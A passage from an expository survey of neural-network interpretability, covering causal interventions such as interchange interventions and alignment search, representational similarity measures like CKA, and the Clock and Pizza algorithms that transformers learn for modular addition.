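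Removing information at an earlier layer raises a further problem, because the rest of the network can rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the later layers still recovered most of it, scoring only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. Later layers may recompute the property from other information or convert a nonlinear trace of it into a linear one. Networks can also compensate when researchers disable components. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda in which later parts of a language model partly compensated for the loss of attention heads, the components that move information between words. The amount of compensation varied from input to input. The output can therefore stay the same even if the intact network relies on the disabled component.

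### Swapping a property between sentences

An interchange intervention replaces information with the corresponding information from another input instead of deleting it. To test whether a network uses the subject's grammatical number, an experimenter runs it on a source sentence, such as "The key to the cabinets", and records the part of the state that she believes carries the subject's number. She then runs the network on a base sentence, "The keys to the cabinet", overwrites that part of the state with the recorded values, and runs the remaining layers to predict a verb.

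In the two imagined models, the base has the coordinates (+1, −1), for a plural subject and a singular nearest noun. The source has (−1, +1). Their verbs are:

| Change to the base sentence's state | State | Subject model | Nearest-noun model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (+1, −1) | are | is |
| Subject coordinate from the source | (−1, −1) | is | is |
| Nearest-noun coordinate from the source | (+1, +1) | are | are |

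Each model responds to only one of the swaps, changing its verb to match the new value. The experimenter learns more from a swap than from deletion, because she can predict a specific new output, not just more errors.

She can turn this into a score by writing down the algorithm that she thinks the network follows. Here it has one intermediate variable $v$, the subject's number, which fixes the verb. Let $b_i$ and $s_i$ be the base and source inputs of the $i$-th test, $z$ the part of the network's state that supposedly carries $v$, $f$ the network's output and $A$ the algorithm's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tests in which the two outputs agree after the same swap:

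$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,f(b_i;\; z \leftarrow z(s_i)) = A(b_i;\; v \leftarrow v(s_i))\,\big]$$

The four sentence openings give 16 pairs of base and source. If $z$ is the subject coordinate, the subject model scores 100%. The nearest-noun model scores 50%, because the swap does not affect its output, which matches the predicted verb only by chance.

A perfect score can be misleading if the test sentences don't distinguish the proposed algorithm from the one the model follows. Suppose the experimenter had used only "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinets", in which the two nouns agree in number. She might then have picked the nearest-noun coordinate as $z$ in the nearest-noun model. Swapping it would always produce the verb that the subject algorithm predicts, so she would report 100% for an algorithm that the model does not follow. With all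 four openings, the same hypothesis scores 50%.

### Learning which part of the state to swap

Real networks rarely encode each property in its own neuron. Suppose the subject's number $s$ and the nearest noun's number $n$ are spread over two neurons with activations $(s+n)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(s-n)/\sqrt{2}$. Copying either neuron's activation from another sentence transfers a mixture of the two properties. But if we first rotate the state, by taking the sum and difference of the activations and dividing each by $\sqrt{2}$, we recover $s$ and $n$ and can swap one without the other.

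Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns such a rotation from data. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the swap as

$$\hat{h} = W^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,W h_b + D\,W h_s\big]$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the states for the base and the source, and $W$ is an invertible matrix (in the original method, a rotation). $D$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that selects how many of the rotated coordinates to copy from the source. Multiplying by $W^{-1}$ converts the result back to the network's original coordinates, and the network continues running from that state.

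The experimenter chooses the algorithm, the layer and the number of coordinates. She then freezes the network's weights and trains $W$ by gradient descent so that, after each swap, the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. She measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs she has not used in training. A later method, Model Alignment Search, extends the idea to swaps between two networks.

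The experimenter trains the rotation, as they would a probe, but it can succeed only if the network's own readout produces the predicted output from the altered state.

### States that the network never produces

A swap can create a combination of activations that no real input would produce. In a simple example from Grant and colleagues, the natural states for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that with enough swaps this happens for almost any shape except a box whose sides run parallel to the axes. The keys and cabinet example avoids the problem because all four combinations of the two numbers occur in real sentences.

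Three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search in a language model with 7 billion parameters, produced altered states that lay further from the natural states than the natural states lie from each other. This does not by itself invalidate a result. For example, if the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix $M$, and the deviation $\delta$ from the natural state $h$ satisfies $M\delta = 0$, then $M(h+\delta) = Mh$ and the deviation has no effect.

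Other deviations matter more. An unnatural state may activate a normally inactive pathway that produces the predicted output, so the experiment seems to confirm a mechanism that the network does not normally use. It may also change behaviour in contexts that the experimenter did not test. Grant and colleagues constructed small examples of both. As a partial remedy, they propose adding a term to the training objective that penalises altered states for differing from natural ones. In the large model, this reduced the deviation without making the swaps less accurate.

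### Alignment maps that fit almost anything

The map $W$ in an interchange intervention does not have to be linear, and a linear map may miss a property that the network encodes nonlinearly. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the map, any algorithm that gives the right answers for a task fits any network that also does, so the test cannot show which algorithm the network uses.

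The proof assumes that the inputs are countable, as sentences are, and that the network gives different inputs different states at every layer. It also assumes that every output is reachable from some state at every layer, and that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm. Since every input has its own state, a sufficiently irregular map can assign each swap to some state that yields the required output. Pimentel and colleagues' argument about equal information also assumes distinct states. In both cases every network meets the criterion, so meeting it provides no information about a particular network.

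Sutter and colleagues also tested how flexible a map has to be in practice. In their main language task, Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters completed sentences such as "Kristi gave it to", after an introduction that names Juana and Kristi. The algorithm they tested checks the order in which the names appear and then picks the recipient's name.

- With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights, which had learned nothing.
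- The algorithm could also be fitted to the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task.
- With a linear map, accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained large model, and over the course of training it rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

These results favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues could not find a principled argument for them. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. As with usable information, a family of maps may be too narrow to capture what the network does, or so broad that a map can learn the task itself.

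The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that an experimenter could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. Testing on new words and repeating the whole search on a network with random weights would therefore catch many false successes.

Neither check guarantees a unique explanation. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues, which found that many algorithms can fit the same network. To distinguish between two algorithms that both pass, the experimenter needs a swap for which they predict different outputs. The sentences with disagreeing nouns provide such a swap for the two agreement rules.

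### Steering without decoding

Amnesic probing found properties that were decodable but apparently unused. Nadaf reports the opposite mismatch in the same six language models whose colour probes failed their controls. He studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a task. To obtain one for naming capital cities, he averaged a model's internal states over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over 15 without. He then added the difference, at various strengths, to the model's state on a new prompt without examples.

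For comparison, Nadaf used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to an intermediate state to rank the possible next tokens. He counted a task as decodable if the right answer was among the top ten tokens for more than 10% of items at the best layer, before any steering. He counted it as steerable if adding the vector gave more than 10% correct answers. Of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and 6 models, 58 were both, ten were steerable but not decodable, three were decodable but not steerable, and one was neither. In one of the Llama models, steering produced the right capital for up to 88% of countries, while the lens never found it for more than 6%.

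Nadaf also applied the output step directly to vectors that steered the model with over 90% accuracy, and the top tokens were mostly meaningless fragments. He attributes this to function vectors encoding an instruction rather than an answer. An instruction such as "name the capital" can take effect at an early layer, and later layers then look up the city, so a tool that searches the vector for "Paris" would find nothing.

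This is plausible, but the ten cases are weaker evidence than they appear. In five of them, a small neural-network probe, checked against shuffled labels, could decode the answer, so the information was present in a form the lens could not read. Three of the other five concern the colours of objects, and there the control was too easy to pass by guessing, so the probe results are not very informative. That leaves two cases in which steering worked and a reasonably sensitive decoder found nothing. The scoring also differed, since steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in a short generated text, whereas the lens had to find it in the next token.

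Successful steering also does not show that a model normally uses the direction. Nadaf reports the best result over many layers and strengths, up to five times the natural size of the vector, and the model may never reach the steered state by itself. Steering does establish that the later layers can turn this change into the right behaviour. It also shows that failing to decode a property with one standard tool is poor evidence that nothing in the state can control that property.

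### Showing that a component matters and showing what it does

Removal and steering can show that a component is causally relevant, but they reveal little about its causal role, and even the size of the effect can mislead. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. When researchers suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing is disrupted at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the song deteriorates but then recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, so the immediate effect exaggerates the region's own contribution.

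Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state the operation they think a component performs, then use that hypothesis to predict where and when an intervention will have an effect, which later quantities will change, and which will stay the same.

For the subject model, the hypothesis is that one coordinate carries the subject's number to the verb. Swapping that coordinate should turn "are" into "is", "have" into "has", and "were" into "was", even when several words separate the subject from the verb. The choice of verb and its tense should not change, and swapping the number of the noun nearest the verb should have no effect if that noun is not the subject. If the swap turned "were" into "is", the coordinate would be carrying tense as well as number, and the hypothesis would need revising even though the coordinate affects the verb.

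## Can two networks share a representation and compute different functions?

Two networks can have identical representations but unrelated outputs, or identical outputs but representations with a very low similarity score. A calculation with two inputs proves both. It also explains how two recent theorems can both be true, although one separates representation from function and the other derives similar function from similar representation.

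### A calculation with two inputs

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be uncorrelated inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In the example of the keys and the cabinet, they could be the grammatical numbers of the subject and the nearest noun, each coded as +1 or −1 across the four sentence openings. A network maps the inputs to a hidden state with two coordinates, and its readout outputs a weighted sum of those coordinates.

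The subject model and the nearest-noun model both have the hidden state $(x_1, x_2)$, but one reads out the first coordinate and the other reads out the second. The CKA between their hidden states is 1, as before, while their outputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are uncorrelated.

Now suppose two networks both output $x_1$. A lean network has the hidden state $(x_1, 0)$, and a padded network has the hidden state $(x_1, 10x_2)$. Both readouts take the first coordinate, so the outputs agree on every input. With $X$ for the lean network's states and $Y$ for the padded network's, the three products in the formula for CKA, each divided by the number of inputs $n$, are

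$$\tfrac{1}{n}X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tfrac{1}{n}X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tfrac{1}{n}Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&100\end{pmatrix}$$

The factors of $n$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{1}{1\times\sqrt{1^2+100^2}} \approx 0.01$$

If we replace 10 with another factor $a$, the score is $1/\sqrt{1+a^4}$, which is 0.71 for $a=1$ and 0.11 for $a=3$. Scaling up a quantity that the readout ignores can therefore bring the score arbitrarily close to zero.

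The score can be almost as low when neither network has discarded $x_2$, as the lean network did, and both hold the same information. For example, one network could have the state $(10x_1, x_2)$ and a readout that takes a tenth of the first coordinate, while the other has the state $(x_1, 10x_2)$ and a readout that takes the first coordinate unchanged. Both output $x_1$, and a linear probe can recover both inputs from either network, yet CKA is $200/10{,}001$, or about 0.02.

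### Which networks have a fixed geometry?

Braun and colleagues worked out how far this freedom extends in a two-layer linear network, which computes the hidden state $h = W_1x$ and the output $\hat{y} = W_2h$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1) = W_2W_1$$

The first layer can therefore change the hidden state from $h$ to $Qh$ while the readout reverses this. If the columns of $H$ are the hidden states for all the inputs, the table of similarities between inputs is $H^\top H$, and the transformation turns it into $H^\top Q^\top QH$. Rotations and reflections leave the table unchanged because they satisfy $Q^\top Q = I$, but most other choices of $Q$ alter it.

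Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) made the same observation when they proposed CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They accepted that such a change does not seem to alter how the network operates, which is a reason to want a score that the change does not affect. They chose a score that it does affect, for two main reasons. First, a score unaffected by every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. Second, networks trained from different random weights tend to have the same large directions in their representations, so the relative sizes of directions carry information about what training produces. CKA is therefore designed to be sensitive to these sizes, even where they make no difference to the output.

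Braun and colleagues then divided the networks that reach the lowest possible training error into four nested or overlapping classes, according to what else they minimise:

| Class | Also minimises | Table of similarities |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | Size of the whole map, $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | $\lVert H\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Fixed by the training data |
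| Minimum weight-norm solutions | $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Fixed by the training data |

The general and least-squares classes restrict only the product $W_2W_1$, and $Q$ cancels out of that product. The two minimum-norm classes restrict each layer separately, so only rotations and reflections of the hidden state remain free. In the two-input example, the squared weights add up to 2 in the lean network, which belongs to both minimum-norm classes, and to 102 in the padded network, which belongs to neither.

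Braun and colleagues used a task in which a network learns where 16 items, such as a pea, belong in a hierarchy of categories. They found a least-squares solution in which the items' hidden states, plotted together, form a picture of an elephant. This solution performs the task perfectly, but the similarities between its hidden states do not reflect the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, two items' hidden states are more similar the closer the items are in the hierarchy. Braun and colleagues call representations "task-agnostic" if their similarities depend on the particular weights, and "task-specific" if the training data determine their similarities.

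In a minimum weight-norm linear network, the task determines the similarities between hidden states, but different tasks can produce the same similarities. The network's whole map has the singular value decomposition $W_2W_1 = USV^\top$. $V$ and $S$ describe which combinations of the inputs affect the outputs and how strongly, and $U$ describes how the network assembles those combinations into outputs. The similarity between the hidden states of inputs $x$ and $x'$ is $x^\top VSV^\top x'$, which does not involve $U$. A network that outputs $x_1$ and one that outputs $-x_1$ can therefore both have minimal weights and the hidden state $(x_1, 0)$. The CKA between their hidden states is then 1, although their outputs always have opposite signs.

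Minimal weights rule out the earlier example, in which two networks share the state $(x_1, x_2)$ but one outputs $x_1$ and the other outputs $x_2$. Each network would drop the input it does not need, and CKA would fall from 1 to 0.

### How the class of solution affects comparisons

The class of solution two networks belong to can affect a comparison of their representations more than whether they compute the same function. Braun and colleagues moved small linear networks at random through the solutions of each class and compared pairs of networks along the way. The moves changed the networks' hidden states but not their outputs on the training data.

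They first measured how well a linear regression could predict one network's hidden states from the other's. The fit was slightly better on average when the two networks computed the same function, but it depended more on the class of solution. The worst fits came from predicting a task-agnostic representation from a task-specific one, because the task-specific representation leaves out input directions that the task does not need.

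The study also used representational similarity analysis, which correlates the distances between inputs in one network with the distances in the other. The correlation fluctuated unpredictably whenever one of the networks was task-agnostic, whether or not the functions matched. It was stable between task-specific networks, but it was not perfect if one had minimal weights and the other minimal representations. A linear decoder fitted to a network at the start of a walk soon failed, although the network's output had not changed.

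### Why noise in the weights matters and noise in the inputs does not

Trained networks often have representations that reflect their task, even though representation and function can easily vary independently. Robustness to noise may explain this, but the explanation depends on where the noise enters.

If each input contains random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the lean and padded networks make the same error, because both pass on the noise in $x_1$ and ignore the noise in $x_2$. If the noise is in the readout weights instead, they change from $(1, 0)$ to $(1+e_1, e_2)$. The lean network's error is then $e_1x_1$, which has variance $\sigma^2$. The padded network's error is $e_1x_1 + 10e_2x_2$, which has variance $101\sigma^2$, because its readout no longer ignores the large quantity $10x_2$.

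Braun and colleagues prove the general version for linear networks. With $P$ training examples, suitably scaled noise and constants $c$ and $c'$ that do not depend on the choice of solution, the expected losses are

$$\text{input noise: } \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2 + c \qquad\qquad \text{weight noise: } \frac{1}{2P}\big(\lVert H\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2 + c'\big)$$

The effect of input noise depends only on the network's overall map, $W_2W_1$, so every least-squares solution is equally robust to it. The effect of weight noise depends on exactly the quantity that minimum representation-norm solutions minimise, so only those solutions are maximally robust to it. Networks with the same $W_2W_1$ give the same output for every input, so task-specific representations do not improve accuracy on new data.

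Training methods that favour small weights could have a similar effect, and Braun and colleagues suggest this as one reason different systems develop similar representations. However, they treat it as a bias of particular training methods and warn against assuming, without a specific reason, that representations and functions agree.

### What happens in trained and nonlinear networks

The theorems describe which solutions exist, whatever the training method. Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons*, show that ordinary choices made before training can lead to very different solutions. They trained linear networks on the same task until all of them computed the same function. The similarity tables of the hidden layers were alike or different depending on the size of the random initial weights. Very wide networks that learned different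 tasks looked dissimilar if their initial weights were small and similar if they were large. A network with many neurons and large initial weights can learn a task while its hidden layer stays close to its random starting point, so the hidden layer reveals little about the task.

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, learned three tasks. On each task, CKA grouped the networks by architecture, although they had all learned the same task.

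To test nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons to recognise handwritten digits. The neurons were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. They then changed the trained networks in four ways that left the outputs on the training images exactly the same, and measured the error on test images as they added noise.

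| Change to the network | Effect of input noise | Effect of weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| Scale a neuron's incoming weights and undo this in its outgoing weights | Same as before | More harmful |
| Add neurons with random incoming weights and no outgoing weights | Same as before | More harmful |
| Duplicate neurons and halve the outgoing weights of each copy | Same as before | More harmful, but less so than for the other expansions |
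| Add weights for input directions absent from the training images | More harmful | Same as before |

Duplicated neurons are less affected by noise because their errors partly average out. With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the test error. These results match the linear theory. In a separate demonstration, the researchers altered a network's hidden activations for 1,024 images so that together they formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before.

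The elephant picture preserves the predicted digit but not the network's confidence in it. The researchers made all these changes after training, so the experiments show that such networks exist but not that training on digits would produce them. The networks also had only one hidden layer, so the results do not establish how much of this freedom large language models have in practice.

### Minimal networks on hard tasks

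In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that hard tasks remove much of this freedom. Their theorems concern pairs of nearly minimal networks, meaning that the task needs most of their neurons. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's states into the other's without losing information. Strong alignment requires individual neurons to match, apart from scale.

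Their first theorem shows that weak alignment at two successive layers forces strong alignment at the earlier one. The response of a ReLU has a kink where its input crosses zero. If a linear map relates the two networks both before and after the ReLUs, it must carry each kink that the next layer uses in one network onto a kink in the other, which ties individual neurons together. The share of matching neurons is at least

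$$\frac{m}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of neurons in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number that any network of that design must use at that layer to do the task equally well. If the task needs 80 of 100 neurons, at least 80% must match, but if it needs only 5, the theorem guarantees only 5%.

Yamins and Nayebi's second theorem shows that, for such networks, weak alignment at the last layer spreads back to the earlier layers. They conclude that the choice of similarity measure matters little on hard tasks, and that similar representations in brains and artificial networks are probably inevitable.

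This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' results. Linear networks have no kinks, so nothing restricts $Q$. A minimal network has none of the unused or duplicated neurons found in the digit experiment, but Braun and colleagues describe modern networks as having many more weights than their tasks require. Neither paper answers the empirical question of how close a large trained model comes to being minimal. Strong alignment also allows each ReLU neuron its own scale, so two strongly aligned networks can still have a low CKA.

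The second theorem also works backwards from the end of the network. If two networks have matching final layers, the theorem limits how far their representations can differ, but it does not show that networks with matching hidden representations compute the same function.

### Why similar representations can still guarantee functional similarity

Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity. They use "representational similarity" to mean shared information about the whole input $X$, and "functional similarity" to mean shared information about the correct answer $Y$, so their result does not contradict the example of two networks that share a hidden state but have uncorrelated outputs.

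The proof is short. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the two representations and $Y = f(X)$ the answer, which depends only on the input. If $Z_2$ adds nothing about $X$ once we know $Z_1$, it cannot add anything about $f(X)$, so

$$I(Y; Z_2 \mid Z_1) \le I(X; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = 0$$

The same holds with $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ exchanged. The converse is false, because two representations can contain the same information about one answer but differ in what else they contain.

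For the two networks with the hidden state $(x_1, x_2)$, the theorem implies that an ideal readout could produce $x_1$, $x_2$, or their product from either network. The networks' outputs differ because their actual readouts differ, and the theorem does not cover those. Braun and colleagues, by contrast, count the actual readout $W_2$ as part of the function and compare representations by their geometry.

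The table applies both pairs of definitions to the examples from the start of the section.

| Hidden states | Outputs | CKA | Same information about the input | Same information about $x_1$ | Same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_1, x_2)$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| $(x_1, 0)$ and $(x_1, 10x_2)$ | $x_1$ and $x_1$ | 0.01 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $(10x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_1, 10x_2)$ | $x_1$ and $x_1$ | 0.02 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

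Every row with a yes in the fourth column also has a yes in the fifth, as the theorem requires. Neither column determines the answer in the last.

If readouts are unlimited, Pimentel and colleagues' argument about probes implies that almost every pair of networks meets the theorem's condition, so the theorem does not distinguish between them.

Almudévar and Ortega therefore prove a second version for usable information. Two representations are functionally similar for a chosen family of maps if maps from that family can convert each representation into the other without loss, and if composing two maps from the family always gives another member. For example, with linear maps, if $h_2 = Ah_1$, then any linear readout of the second representation is also a linear readout of the first, because $w^\top h_2 = (w^\top A)h_1$. This version is more informative because a linear map often cannot convert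 one network's representation into another's.

They tested the prediction on 58 image classifiers, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. They used stitching, which feeds one network's representation through a small trained map into the later layers of another. A pair counted as functionally similar if the stitched network kept more than 95% of the original accuracy. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the share of functionally similar pairs. Many pairs with low representational similarity were also functionally similar, as expected if high representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity.

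The two networks in each pair had the same general type of architecture and had learned to classify the same set of images, so the experiment included no pairs that share a representation but have learned different tasks. Stitching might have rated such pairs as similar anyway, because it tests whether one network's representation can serve the other's readout, not whether the two readouts agree.

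### What similarity scores imply about linear decoding

Real networks rarely score exactly 1, and neither theorem says what a CKA of 0.8 would mean. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give an interpretation in terms of linear readouts. Choose a target $z$, which assigns one number to each input. Fit the best linear readout of that target from each representation, with a penalty on large weights, and take the inner product of the two resulting signals, $Xw^*$ and $Yv^*$. Then average over random targets whose values for different inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. Once normalised, this average is exactly linear CKA:

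$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\langle Xw^*, Yv^*\rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\langle Xw^*, Xw^*\rangle\;\mathbb{E}\,\langle Yv^*, Yv^*\rangle}}$$

This explains the score of 0.02 for the networks with the states $(10x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_1, 10x_2)$. If the target is $x_1$, the readouts produce signals proportional to $100x_1$ and $x_1$, which are perfectly correlated. The same is true for $x_2$. But if the target is $x_1 + x_2$, the signals are proportional to $100x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 100x_2$, and their correlation is 0.02. Each readout gives more weight to the direction that is already large, because using a small one would require large weights. If the penalty is on the size of the decoded signal instead of the weights, the same procedure gives a score based on canonical correlation analysis, an older measure. This score is 1 for these two networks because it is unchanged by invertible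 linear maps.

Harvey and colleagues also relate decoding to the Procrustes distance, the distance that remains between two representations after one is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. If the representations are suitably normalised and this distance is small, the average difference between the decoded signals must also be small. The reverse holds only if the difference between the two similarity tables is concentrated in a few dimensions. Two representations can therefore support similar linear readouts on average and still have noticeably different shapes.

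Each of these comparisons uses the same target for both representations. A CKA of 1 means that the best penalised readouts would agree, up to scale, for any shared target. The networks that output $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the same state have a CKA of 1, but they have different targets.

Averaging over targets can also hide a difference between models on the target that matters. In the example of the keys and the cabinet, tripling the nearest noun's coordinate in both models and deleting the subject's coordinate from one left CKA at 0.99. If the target is the subject's number, the best readout recovers it from the model that kept the subject's coordinate but outputs zero for every sentence from the other model, so the inner product of the two outputs is zero. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers with a specific hypothesis could compare representations on a chosen target instead of averaging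 over all targets.

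## Can two trained networks run different algorithms on the same learned structure?

Two networks trained on modular addition can both learn to represent numbers as points on circles, then combine them in ways that produce different patterns in their outputs. The linear networks discussed above show that such differences are possible, but the networks here learned through ordinary training, on a task simple enough that researchers can reconstruct much of the computation. Whether the networks run different algorithms depends on how finely one describes that computation, and researchers have disagreed about this since 2023.

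### Numbers on a circle

Modular addition starts again from zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. A clock face has modulus 12. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). A network trained on this task receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, as separate tokens and gives each possible answer a score. Nothing in the input shows that 8 lies between 7 and 9. The network has to learn a vector for each number, called its embedding.

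*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes a circular arrangement of these embeddings as a robust regularity across seven earlier studies. For modulus $n$, the number $t$ sits at the point

$$\big(\cos(wt),\ \sin(wt)\big), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{n}$$

where the whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. When $n$ is prime, changing $k$ keeps the same points but puts the numbers on them in a different order. Networks usually learn several circles with different frequencies.

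Not all networks arrange the numbers in circles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and kept those that answered every validation example correctly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test of circularity, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some that failed arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Both algorithms that the study compares start from circles.

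### Two ways to add 8 and 6

On a clock face, each number is 30° further round than the one before, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described, adds the angles. The total is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 2 is at 60°.

The network stores coordinates, not angles, so it has to use the identities

$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\cos v - \sin u\sin v, \qquad \sin(u+v) = \sin u\cos v + \cos u\sin v$$

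Adding the angles of 8, at (−0.5, −0.87), and 6, at (−1, 0), gives (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°. The calculation multiplies the coordinates of one number by those of the other. A transformer's attention mechanism can do this because it multiplies quantities computed from the inputs.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43), which lies at 210° and 0.87 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 420°, or 60°, so the answer is again 2. Other pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The midpoint of 0 and 2, for example, is at 30°, which also doubles to 60°. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc.

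Doubling an angle does not require the network to multiply the inputs together. Zhong and colleagues point out that

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

and a layer of ReLUs can compute absolute values, since $|x|$ is the sum of the ReLU outputs for $x$ and $-x$.

The Pizza fails for 1 and 7. They are at 30° and 210°, on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no angle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, but 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10, so no readout could recover both answers from the midpoint alone. The Clock works for 1 and 7 because it adds their angles, and 30° + 210° = 240°, the position of 8.

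The scores that the two algorithms give to a candidate answer $c$ show the same difference:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

For 8 and 6, the correct answer scores 1 under the Clock and 0.87 under the Pizza. For 1 and 7, the Pizza gives every answer a score of zero. A network can compensate by combining several circles, because numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

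### Evidence from one network of each kind

Zhong and colleagues examined two one-layer transformers in detail, both trained on addition modulo 59. Model A gave the two numbers fixed, equal attention, so before its ReLU layer it could only add their embeddings. Model B had ordinary, learned attention. They concluded that Model A runs the Pizza algorithm and Model B runs the Clock algorithm.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
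|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetry compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the embedding of $a$ and in the embedding of $b$. In the Pizza, the score depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so the two responses are the same. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the two responses generally differ.

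Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by the score's spread over all pairs. It is close to 0 if the difference largely determines the score, as in the Pizza, and close to 1 if the difference hardly matters.

For Model A, Zhong and colleagues also isolated each of the three main circles and compared all the resulting scores with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas share a factor, the Clock formula would explain roughly 80% of the variance even in a perfect Pizza's scores, so the 75% is not evidence that Model A is partly a Clock.

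With one circle isolated, Model A's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs, while Model B's did not vary with the difference. The case for calling Model B a Clock is weaker, however, because the score it gave to the correct answer varied with $a+b$, which the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that Model B's last step is imperfect.

The architecture affects which pattern appears but does not determine it. As Zhong and colleagues replaced more of the fixed attention with learned attention, the networks changed fairly sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like, and wider networks needed more learned attention before they changed. But after several attempts, the researchers also found a Pizza in a very wide network with fully learned attention. Another network with learned attention looked like a Pizza early in training but not later.

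### Circles that remain visible but contribute little

Model A's embeddings contain three more circles, each paired with a main circle and arranged to help with the pairs of numbers that the main circle handles badly. For example, suppose that neighbours on a main circle differ by 2, in the order 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 58, then 1, 3, 5 and so on. Then 0 and 1 are almost opposite each other, so the Pizza does badly on them. A second circle in ordinary counting order puts 0 and 1 side by side.

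These extra circles now matter very little. The three main circles alone give 99.7% accuracy and all six give 100%, a difference of about ten pairs out of 3,481. The extra circles alone give 16.7%. In a similar network early in training, removing such a circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles form early to cover the main circles' weak points, and that the pressure to keep weights small later removes most of their influence on the answer.

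A probe could find all six circles. As with phrase boundaries in BERT, only removal reveals that three of them contribute almost nothing.

### One abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a higher level of description. They call this algorithm the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

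The exact theorem splits a modular sum into smaller ones. Take 50 + 51 (mod 91), where 91 = 7 × 13. Modulo 7, the two numbers are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, so the answer must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. Modulo 13, they are 11 and 12, which add up to 10, so the answer must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The answer is 10, the only number below 91 in both lists.

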